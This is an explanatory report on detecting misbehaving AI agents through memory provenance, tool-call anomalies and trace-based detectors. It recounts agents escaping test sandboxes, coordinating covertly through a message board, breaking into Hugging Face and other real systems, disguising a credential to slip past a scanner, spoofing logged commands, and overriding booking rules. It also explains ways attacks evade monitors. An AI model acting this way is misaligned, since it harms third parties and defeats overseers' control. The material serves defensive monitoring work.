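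Their strictest version did much better. It asks a model seven questions, including whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories, and then has a second model look for signs that the attacker manipulated the first. On average it let in 15% of malicious entries with the three larger models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a check on retrieved entries reduced the overall attack success rate to below 12% with the larger models and about 20% with Llama, with little loss of accuracy on normal work. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence and couldn't adapt to it. The researchers also chose the weights by intuition.

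### How a summary can erase an entry's origin

Louck argued in June 2026 that both content and ordinary provenance records are unreliable because an attacker can alter them indirectly. In Louck's example, a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups are mentioned, and the agent saves a note about it in its own words. Later, a user asks about backups and the agent sends the list. By then, the note looks like the agent's own knowledge, and its link to the web page may be gone.

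Louck calls this laundering and describes two other ways to do it. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, which then appears to come from the tool. Or an attacker may plant several entries that agree, so that they look like independent confirmation.

Some defences record which source an entry derives from, but they infer the link by comparing texts. A paraphrase can hide that link, so these systems need a default for entries of unclear origin. In Louck's tests, a version that trusted such entries let through 78% of attacks that used summaries. A stricter version that distrusted them stopped all of those attacks but also blocked every legitimate action based on an entry of unclear origin. Both versions let through 74% of attacks that went through a trusted tool.

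Louck's remedy is to attach the origin to each entry when the software writes it and never let a later rewrite raise the entry's trust level. The software determines the origin from the channel the text arrived through, such as the user's messages, an authenticated tool or a web page, and ignores any claims about origin in the text itself. A summary of untrusted text is also untrusted, as is the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

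The agent can still use untrusted entries in its replies. But before the agent makes a payment, changes settings or transfers data, the software checks the important value in the tool call, such as the recipient. If that value comes from an untrusted entry, the software allows the action only when two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

Suppose a customer's email leads the support agent to store a new address for another customer, and the agent later tries to send a refund confirmation there. The software would find that the address came from an untrusted entry and look for two sources that confirm it. The shop's lookup_order and lookup_customer tools probably wouldn't count as two sources if they read the same database, because Louck requires sources with separate administrators and no shared data. The shop would then have to ask the customer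 whose address was changed to confirm it.

This makes the cautious labelling rule, which would give most of the shop's entries a low trust level, less restrictive than it first appears. The agent can still use those entries to learn that a customer prefers refunds or has a broken kettle, but it needs confirmation before using them to decide where money or data goes.

Louck tested the remedy, origin-bound memory, with eight models against four alternatives. Without any defence, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time and laundered ones 68%. Scoring the content stopped the direct attacks but left the success rate of laundered ones at 68%. Tracking derivation links reduced that rate to 47%. With origin-bound memory, no attack succeeded, and the agent performed all the legitimate actions that had enough confirmation. The defence also held in 96 attack runs on Mem0, which rewrote entries without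 removing the labels, and against four attacks published by other researchers.

The software blocks the attacks by a fixed rule, so these zeros mainly confirm that the rule works as designed when the labels are correct. Louck also built the benchmark and the versions of the competing defences. A computer check of the rule covered a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and Louck extended the result to larger systems with an argument worked out partly by hand.

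The check mainly assumes that the software labels every channel correctly. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, its output gets a trusted label. Requiring two confirmations limits this risk for values from untrusted entries, but when Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The software must also know which entry supplied the value in a tool call, which is difficult if the model has combined several pieces of text. The check may not catch an entry that waives the order lookup for small refunds, because it changes a procedure without supplying a recipient or an amount.

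Microsoft's field case shows two more limits. If an assistant treats the text in a button's link as something the user typed, the software would label the company's instruction as coming from the user. Even with the correct label, the instruction could bias a recommendation, because Louck's check applies only to actions and not to what the agent tells the user.

The approach would also give an operator a new log to monitor, which records every decision to allow or refuse an action. Louck suggests looking for channels that suddenly produce many trusted entries and for refusals that cluster around one source. The shop could also count refusals by entry. If one entry led to twelve refused emails in a day, an engineer would know which entry to read and which session to open, even though the store had grown by only one entry.

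## What do unusual tool calls indicate?

A poisoned memory entry is dangerous mainly because it can change an agent's tool calls. An unusual tool call is therefore closer to the harm than an unusual memory write, but the operator still has to work out the cause. An outsider may be steering the agent, something may have broken, or the organization may have just released a new version.

The table lists six patterns and, for each one, the check that best distinguishes between its possible causes. The examples come from the invented support agent, and the last row adds a second agent.

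| Pattern | Hostile cause | Fault | Harmless cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst or loop | An injected instruction to fetch many customers' records | A tool times out and the model retries | A sale brings in more customers | Calls per session, error codes, and whether the arguments repeat |
| New tool or destination | Someone uses stolen credentials or sends data to their own server | The model invents a tool name, or a setting contains a wrong address | A release adds a tool | The release log and the owner of the destination |
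| Unusual order, such as reading a private record and then messaging an outsider | Theft of a customer's data | The software mixes up two sessions | The shop starts emailing couriers about lost parcels | Whose data it is, and whether the recipient should have it |
| Odd arguments | An injected instruction to inflate a refund | The software confuses pounds and pence | A business returns 100 kettles | The order record, and whether other sessions have the same error |
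| Repeated refused requests | Someone is testing what the agent may do | A credential has expired | The shop has lowered its refund limit | Whether the request changes after each refusal |
| Unusual traffic between agents | A compromised agent passes on instructions | Two agents keep handing each other the same task | The shop has added a new workflow | The customer request behind the messages, and the list of permitted routes |

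### Bursts and loops

AWS suggests alerts for when tool calls reach three times their baseline rate and for when reasoning tokens, which a model generates while deciding what to do next, reach five times the session average. Both thresholds are rules of thumb from the same cost guidance as the "2x per hour" rule for memory. AWS advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data before setting any threshold, since a shorter history leads to false alarms.

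An operator has to decide whether to measure the baseline rate for the whole agent or for each session. The support agent averages 500 calls an hour, so an alert for the whole agent would go off at 1,500. The session with forty calls to lookup_customer would hardly change the hour's total, but it would easily exceed the per-session threshold of 18 calls. Counting per session also avoids false alarms during a sale, as it does for memory writes. A thief could still fetch one extra record in each of forty sessions. To catch that, the shop would have to count how many different customers' records each user's sessions have opened over a week or a month.

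When calls per session rise in many sessions at once, a slow database is a likely cause. AWS recommends checking whether the problem also appears in the service's general metrics. The alert should go to the infrastructure team if it does, or to an agent's developers if the problem is tied to that agent's identifier.

Reasoning token counts may be useful for monitoring security as well as costs. OpenAI examined a large group of its own agents that had attacked another company in July 2026 (described below). Agents that had been allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the others. But an honest agent with a hard task also reasons for a long time, so a high count is a reason to read the session, though it is weak evidence of the cause.

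### New tools and destinations

The support agent has six tools, so a call to a seventh is easy to find. If the model made up the name, the software returns an error and nothing happens. If the call succeeds, somebody must have added the tool, and the release log should show who added it and when. A working tool missing from the release log is a serious sign, because it means someone changed the agent's configuration without following the shop's normal process.

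AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, which looks for agents that call a service for the first time, at an unusual hour or from an unexpected location. The location helps because stolen credentials would explain both a new service and an unfamiliar network, whereas a software release often explains the new service but seldom the unfamiliar network.

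The same rule works badly for email addresses. Many customers who receive a refund are getting their first email from the agent, so alerting on every new address could produce up to 200 alerts a day. The shop would do better to check each address against the customer's record and limit new-destination alerts to things that rarely change, such as the servers its software connects to.

### Order and arguments

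Security teams often look for an agent that reads private data and then sends something outside. This pattern is alarming when a coding agent opens a file of passwords and then contacts an unknown server. But the support agent follows the same pattern when it processes an ordinary refund, as in the kettle session, so a rule based on tool names would flag about 200 such sessions a day.

The shop therefore has to look at the arguments. If the agent read customer 4471's record and then emailed somebody else, the order deserves attention. In a theft, the trace should contain text instructing the agent to send the data to that recipient. If the software mixed up two sessions, a second customer's session from the same minute may contain the opposite error. If the recipient is a courier, the new procedure should be in the release log.

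Odd values also need to be compared with other calls and with the shop's records. Suppose the agent tries to refund £3,400 when the kettle on the order costs £34. The shop's £100 limit would stop the payment, but the attempt still needs an explanation. The amount is correct if the order record lists 100 kettles. If a new release sends amounts in pence to a payment service that expects pounds, every refund the agent has attempted since the release will be a hundred times too large. A single inflated refund points to something in that session, such as an instruction in the customer's message.

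### Refused requests

A refused request does no harm, and what the agent does next is more useful evidence than the refusal. When a credential has expired, the agent tends to repeat the same request, and the same error appears in every session that uses the tool. When the shop has lowered its refund limit, the refusals begin on the day of the change and involve amounts between the new limit and the old one.

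A refusal is more worrying when the agent changes the request to get past it. Suppose the software refuses a refund of £120, and the agent then issues two refunds of £60 for the same order. Each is under the limit, so a check on individual calls allows both. The shop would notice only if it added up the refunds for each order.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one of its calls because the call contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. It stated this aim both to the user and in its reasoning. The account doesn't mention any outsider telling it to do this. A workaround after a refusal is therefore good evidence that an agent is exceeding its permissions, but poor evidence that somebody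 else is steering it.

### Traffic between agents

Suppose the shop adds a warehouse agent that handles replacements, and the support agent messages it whenever a customer wants a replacement. AWS recommends tracking how many messages the agents exchange, how often each workflow runs, how quickly agents respond, how many errors occur between each pair, and which agents communicate. It also recommends searching the logs for loops and for instructions from unexpected sources.

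These measures detect different problems. Two agents that keep returning the same task to each other produce many messages on a permitted route. A compromised agent might send a single message on a new route, which would leave the message rate unchanged. In either case, an investigator can try to trace the messages back to a customer's request. Messages that don't lead back to one are the ones to examine first.

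An operator can count messages only on channels it knows about. If two agents can write to the same folder, they can leave each other notes there, and the notes will appear in the logs as ordinary file operations.

### OWASP's risk categories

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of common software risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, presents ten categories of risk for agents. The categories describe how things go wrong rather than what appears in a log, so the pairings below are approximate.

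| OWASP category | What the records might contain |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | A private record read, then a message to an outsider |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Odd arguments, or a harmful combination of permitted tools |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Repeated refusals, or calls from an unfamiliar location |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | New destinations after an outside tool changes |
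| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Programs or connections without a matching tool call |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A new kind of action after the software retrieves a new entry |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Messages on a new route or from an unverified sender |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Bursts and loops that spread between agents |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Often nothing unusual |
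| ASI10 Rogue agents | Workarounds after refusals, without an outside instruction |

ASI09 is the hardest risk to detect from tool calls. Sotiropoulos et al. describe agents whose confident explanations persuade a person to approve a harmful action. The record would then contain a normal call with a valid approval.

Google Cloud says its detector covers ASI02, ASI03, ASI08 and ASI10, and it adds resource exhaustion as a separate category. It counts endless loops and repeated retries as cascading failures. It lists indirect prompt injection as tool misuse, whereas Sotiropoulos and colleagues put hidden prompts under goal hijack, so two teams could label the same session differently. The categories are more useful for finding gaps in a monitoring plan than for diagnosing a particular alert.

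### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never intended to release. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this, but few incidents have such a detailed public record.

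The test agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a shared store. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

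On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing the research network for open ports. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store, and an alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt store and were leaving messages in it again, this time as folder names.

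OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

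Bursts, new destinations and unexpected traffic between agents had all appeared before the break-in, and people had investigated some of them, but they were hard to interpret. A security test is supposed to generate suspicious network activity, which probably made the 27 June alert easier to dismiss. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know of the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

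Repeated failure may have been the earliest sign. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to probe their environment when the expected tools or internet access didn't work. This suggests that an operator should watch what an agent tries after a tool breaks, even if it broke for a harmless reason.

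*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and they lacked data on a small part of the activity.

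METR also found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained spoofed passages, all on a small scale. The agents had found a way to run a different command from the one they appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the logs correctly recorded the text of each command but the computer then ran something else. In that case, an operator still couldn't rely on a logged tool call to show what ran, which is a strong reason to compare an agent's own records with the operating system's.

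OpenAI now uses a monitor that reads models' reasoning along with their actions. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is OpenAI's own judgement about an incident it had already studied.

### Breaches that a later review found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 security test runs that the company began after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were instructed to break into fictional targets. Their prompt stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them.

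In one incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet before breaking into a company's application. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before the package registry's security system removed it. Anthropic had complete transcripts of these runs and says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

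A rule on destinations would easily have flagged this, without a statistical baseline. A sealed test environment should make no outside connections, so even one proves that something is wrong.

In all three incidents, the tool calls alone would have looked like a deliberate attack. Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models mostly believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. But the set-up doesn't fully explain what happened, since Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

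A similar search at OpenAI uncovered an intrusion into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to parliament. An agent assigned to research medical spending first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting form.

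According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The agent's trace would have contained a failed request, then a new destination, then odd arguments. The agency could have seen only the odd arguments, because the failed request went to a different organisation.

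OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of test and training runs. OpenAI didn't email the agency until 10 September, and used an address for tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer apologised at a hearing on 6 October. OpenAI told the inquiry that the model had been undergoing an evaluation, and that the company was now checking tests as far back as November 2025.

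More cases emerged in India later that month. The Indian Express article *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* describes an advisory that CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, issued on 15 October. AI developers had told CERT-In that their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluations. The models had used credentials and connection settings exposed in places such as public code, and none of the organisations had noticed the access.

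When an agent logs in with exposed credentials, the organisation that owns them has more difficulty detecting the intrusion, because its system records the request as authorised. It might still notice an unfamiliar location or an unusual set of files. The agent's operator can detect the intrusion more easily, because its records contain both the assigned task and the destination of the agent's requests.

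### A long-running model inside OpenAI

The model that disguised a credential was in limited use by OpenAI's own staff, so this case is closer to an ordinary deployment. OpenAI had trained it to work on a problem for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, it had instructions to post its results only on the workplace messaging service Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method.

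This resembles prompt injection, because the model followed instructions in material it had read instead of those from its operator. But the benchmark's organisers meant no harm. An investigator who found the instruction in the trace would know what prompted the submission, but would be wrong to infer an attack.

OpenAI paused the model's deployment after this and similar incidents. Its existing checks covered one action at a time, so they could miss a harmful sequence in which each step looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access.

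OpenAI tested the change by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, but it timed out and had no effect. The shop would probably want an alert for such an attempt even if it failed.

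OpenAI gives no counts or false-alarm rate for the replay. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it might not know about serious cases that the monitor missed. The logs included the model's actions, its comments to the user and its reasoning. OpenAI says it noticed the original problems because it was monitoring a limited group of users, but doesn't say how quickly it did so.

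### A case from ordinary use

There is much less public evidence from customers' agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses a news report from August about an assistant that a person had asked to book gym classes. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

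ASD treats the case as specification gaming. The tools and the destination were probably normal for a booking assistant, so the best evidence would have been in the tool-call arguments, which included a date outside the permitted period and another customer's place on the list. The notice doesn't say what the assistant logged or when anyone detected the problem.

No outsider took control of an agent in any of these incidents, so they are good evidence that a fault or a badly chosen goal can produce every pattern in the first table, including those that look most like theft. They can't show how well the suggested checks would identify a real attacker. The evidence for that comes mostly from laboratory attacks and the security incidents behind OWASP's list.

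### How long detection took

The table compares the delays. The Hugging Face delay runs from the start of the break-in, although OpenAI's first alert about the agents' activity came two weeks earlier.

| Case | Setting | Records available | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Test | Network and identity alerts, transcripts, messages | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
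| Anthropic's three incidents | Tests | Full transcripts | Anthropic, in a review | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | Test | Records of past runs | OpenAI, in a review | Up to 54 days |
| Indian organisations | Research and tests | Not public | The AI developers, in reviews | Not public |
| Long-running model | Internal use | Actions, comments, reasoning | OpenAI, through monitoring | Not public |
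| Gym booking | Customer use | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The longest known detection delays occurred where the operator already had the records but nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting to look. An operator that keeps perfect traces but reads them only after a complaint could have a delay just as long.

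People outside the company may also be the first to notice unusual activity. Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents were using a German wiki as a message board, and that its moderators began deleting the pages in June. One agent then posted directions to a backup page. Researchers linked the agents to OpenAI because about half the accounts had names that referred to the company, and the activity stopped after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site. This evidence is circumstantial, but the moderators could see that the traffic was abnormal without knowing who ran the agents.

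IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a wider collection of cases by Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI. By 30 October, Manifold had listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days. That includes the time companies spent investigating and deciding what to say, so it overstates how long they took to notice. In the Medicare case, the agency received an email after 83 days, and OpenAI had a record of the intrusion for the last 29 of them.

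The list also omits incidents that nobody noticed or reported, which could have had much longer delays. Only 24% of the listed incidents include a full account of the root cause, and only 12% include the exact model and version. For most of them, an outsider can't tell whether the unusual calls came from a bad instruction, a broken tool or a change of model.

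## How do detectors recognise an abnormal session?

An investigator can trace one unusual tool call to its cause, but the support agent completes 2,000 sessions a day, so software has to choose which sessions a person should read. The table lists the main methods from cheapest to most expensive, except for the last, which applies rules before a model judge to reduce the judge's cost.

| Method | What it reads | What it outputs |
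|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation bands | Counts per day or per session | An alert when a count leaves its normal range |
| Transition model | The order of tool names | A score for each session |
| Learned workflow rules | Order, arguments and responses | A verdict and the broken rule |
| Model judge | The request and the agent's actions | A verdict, often with an explanation |
| Hybrid | Every action with rules, selected ones with a model | A verdict on the selected actions |

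### Bands around a baseline

The simplest detector compares today's counts with a baseline. AWS recommends building the baseline from two to four weeks of records. The baseline should cover completion rates, escalation rates, how many reasoning steps the agent takes and how often it picks each tool.

Suppose the support agent issued an average of 200 refunds a day over four weeks, with a standard deviation of 15. If the shop sets a warning at two standard deviations, it gets one when the daily count is below 170 or above 230. If it sets a critical alert at three, it gets one when the count is below 155 or above 245. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, an ordinary day produces a warning about one time in 22 and a critical alert about one time in 370.

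The calculation takes almost no compute, but it shows only that the number of refunds is unusual, not which session to examine. It also misses a thief who obtains ten refunds a day, because that stays well within the normal range.

Four weeks of history contains only four Saturdays. A standard deviation estimated from four values is typically wrong by about 40%, so a separate band for each weekday would be imprecise at first. The baseline also includes any theft that was already under way during those weeks.

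### Fixed and rolling baselines

An agent's normal behaviour changes over time. If the shop starts selling shoes, which customers return more often than kettles, refunds might settle at 260 a day. A baseline fixed at 200 would then produce a critical alert on most days. AWS warns of this and recommends a rolling baseline, recalculated from recent data. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

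But a rolling baseline can miss a gradual attack because the baseline rises with it. Suppose a fraud adds one more refund each day, so that the agent issues 201 refunds on the first day, 202 on the second and 300 on the hundredth. With a fixed baseline, refunds reach the critical limit of 245 after about 45 days. The average of the previous 28 days, though, stays within about 15 refunds of the current day's count. The rise also makes those 28 counts more varied, which widens the band. A typical day is therefore less than one standard deviation above the rolling average, even when refunds have risen by half. The shop could expect about one critical alert in the hundred days, and it would look like a chance spike.

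*From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on security logs, calls this effect baseline normalisation. Statistical tools detect abrupt changes well but may become less sensitive when abnormal behaviour persists. The expiry rule protects the shop's baseline for memory growth from this effect, but no similar rule sets the correct number of refunds.

One remedy is to keep a second, trusted baseline that doesn't update itself. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes comparing current inputs with a "golden" reference, such as a set of examples that people have checked. It suggests measuring the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

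D = Σ p log2(p / q)

Here q is a category's share in the reference, p is its share today, and the sum runs over all categories. D is zero when today's shares match the reference. If refund sessions rise from 10% to 15%, D is about 0.018 bits. With 2,000 sessions a day, chance alone would produce about 0.0004 bits, so the slow fraud would be obvious.

Comparing sessions with a trusted reference would flag a rise in refunds after a shoe sale just as it would flag a harmful change, so a person has to decide which has occurred before the new level becomes normal. Checking whether the requests have changed too helps them decide. AWS separates data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outputs. If customers ask for refunds as often as before but the agent grants more of them, the agent's behaviour has changed. If requests and refunds rise together,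 the cause may be the sale, or customers making false claims.

### Baselines for individual users

An operator could also build a baseline for each user to try to notice when someone else takes over an account. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested this with twelve simulated users, each with their own mix of office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injected instructions. For the last 20 calls, a detector measured how often the agent used each tool, how varied the arguments were and how the calls were spaced in time. It combined these into a Mahalanobis distance, which extends "standard deviations from the average" to many measurements at once.

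One version of the detector learned what was normal from the current session, and the other from the user's earlier sessions. Both had thresholds that flagged 5% of normal calls, so flagging calls at random at the same rate would also catch 5% of the bad ones.

| Attack | Calls flagged, current-session baseline | Calls flagged, earlier-session baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Another person takes over in mid-session | 11.9% | 24.2% |
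| Behaviour shifts gradually | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| Injected calls in an otherwise normal session | 11.4% | 7.2% |

The baseline built from earlier sessions helped most against a sudden takeover, but neither it nor the current-session baseline worked well. The simulated users had overlapping tasks, so real people may be easier to tell apart. The current-session baseline also needed 20 calls before it could start, so it would rarely run on the support agent, which averages six calls per session.

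### Scoring the order of tool calls

Bands ignore the order in which an agent calls its tools. A transition model uses that order. Software goes through past sessions and counts how often each tool followed each other tool, which gives P(next tool | last tool), the probability of the next tool given the last one. It then scores a new session by adding up how surprising each step is:

S = Σ log2(1 / P(next tool | last tool))

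The unit is the bit. A step with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each further halving adds another.

Suppose there is a 0.20 probability that the support agent issues a refund after an order lookup. That step scores 2.3 bits. The agent almost never sends an email straight after a customer lookup, so that step, with a probability of 0.002, scores 9.0 bits. The table uses these and other invented probabilities to score two short sessions.

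| Session | Step | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | Start, then lookup_order | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| | lookup_order, then issue_refund | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| | issue_refund, then send_email | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| | send_email, then end | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| | Total | | 5.6 |
| Unexplained email | Start, then lookup_customer | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| | lookup_customer, then send_email | 0.002 | 9.0 |
| | send_email, then end | 0.50 | 1.0 |
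| | Total | | 12.0 |

Adding the bits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Under this model, about one session in 50 would follow the first sequence exactly, and one in 4,000 the second.

Suppose an injected instruction changes only the recipient of the email in the refund session. The agent calls the same tools in the same order, so every step has the same probability and the score is still 5.6 bits. A refund of £3,400 instead of £34 would also score 5.6 bits. The formula doesn't include the arguments passed to the tools, so no threshold would let it detect either change.

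An attacker can also hide a rare step by adding a harmless one. If the agent calls search_help between the customer lookup and the email, the rare step is replaced by two fairly ordinary ones, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, which together score 6.1 bits instead of 9.0. A model that predicts each step from the previous two tools would be harder to evade, but it has more probabilities to estimate. The support agent has only 36 possible pairs of tools, while an agent with 50 tools has 2,500.

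### How well transitions describe real agents

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) built transition models from twelve public collections of agent traces, including traces from coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents. The models had between 7 and 43 states, one for each kind of activity plus a starting state, and each took less than a second to build. Knowing the previous activity reduced the uncertainty about the next one by 51% to 68%.

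In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) found a weaker pattern in 6,014 calls by an agent doing simulated science experiments. Entropy, the average number of bits per call, was 3.50 with no history, 2.52 given the last tool and 1.93 given the last two. They wanted to predict tools to save model calls, but their result also matters for detection because an unusual step stands out more when ordinary steps score low.

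Cho and colleagues use the average score per step, since a long session would otherwise score high just for being long. But an average can hide a single bad step. In a session with 40 ordinary steps of 1.4 bits each, one 9-bit step raises the average only to 1.6 bits. An operator should therefore also record the highest-scoring step.

A step that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, so Cho and colleagues add one to every count. If the shop has recorded 2,000 calls to lookup_customer, and any of six tools or the end of the session could come next, a new transition gets a probability of 1/2,007 and a score of 11 bits.

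They also derive how many sessions are enough to observe every transition that matters:

N = (1 / p) × ln(r / δ)

In this formula, r is the number of transitions, p is the share of sessions in which the rarest one occurs, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing any of them. The support agent has at most 49 transitions. The shop needs about 6,900 sessions, or three and a half days of traffic, to limit to 5% the chance of missing any transition that occurs in at least one session in 1,000. The formula assumes that sessions are independent and doesn't account for weekly cycles, so two to four weeks is still a sensible period.

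Part of the baseline may remain useful after a change of model. On one set of customer-service benchmarks, a structure built from the traces of four language models could reproduce each model's sequences. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequences more than the model does. But the test checked only whether the transitions had occurred before. A new model could use a rare transition ten times as often, so the shop should still recalculate the transition probabilities.

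Transition models can describe more than tool names. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes each state with true-or-false statements, such as whether a stove is on, and calculates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. In its household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off moved to the state with the stove on in 31 of 184 cases (17%). The shop could include the statement "the email goes to the customer in this session", so that a changed recipient would lead to a different state, but this works only for dangers that somebody has thought to describe.

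### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed to learn such conditions from past sessions. The detector needs the tools' names, inputs, outputs and order, which a gateway can record, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning. It uses normal sessions to learn the order in which tools depend on one another and the circumstances in which the agent takes each action.

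The main example is a clinic agent that tells patients which department to visit. It calls one tool for a list of symptom keywords and a second for recommended departments. It then calls a tool for each recommended department to get a checklist. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may make those two calls in either order.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has occupied in any session, and the software then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all sessions. The keyword tool is on the first level, the recommendation tool on the second and the departments on the third. Tools on the same level may change places.

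The software uses the levels to split each session into execution units. The patient's session becomes two units, one that leads through keywords and recommendation to orthopaedics and one that leads to psychiatry, so a new combination of familiar departments doesn't look abnormal.

A language model then turns each unit into a rule that links conditions to an action, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It merges the rules from units with the same tools, so knee pain and arm pain both become accepted reasons for an orthopaedic visit. Conditions that appear in only a few cases drop out.

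TraceAegis splits each new session into units and looks for each one in its records. An unfamiliar unit is a structural anomaly. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the session's conditions with the rules, and a mismatch is a semantic anomaly. For example, sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry uses the normal tools in the normal order but breaks a rule.

For the support agent, a rule might require refund confirmations to go to the customer who placed the order. TraceAegis could then detect the changed recipient that the transition model missed. But two sets of conditions match if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning, and the model comparing them may ignore extra items. An email sent to the customer and copied to an outsider might therefore pass.

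### Results and limits of TraceAegis

Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and a second agent that files purchase requests at a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half the abnormal sessions had unfamiliar and malicious sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with a wrong link, such as the wrong department.

The table compares TraceAegis with language models that judged the sessions on their own. Recall is the share of abnormal sessions that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged sessions that were abnormal.

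| Detector | Clinic precision | Clinic recall | Purchasing precision | Purchasing recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 97.5% | 77.7% | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
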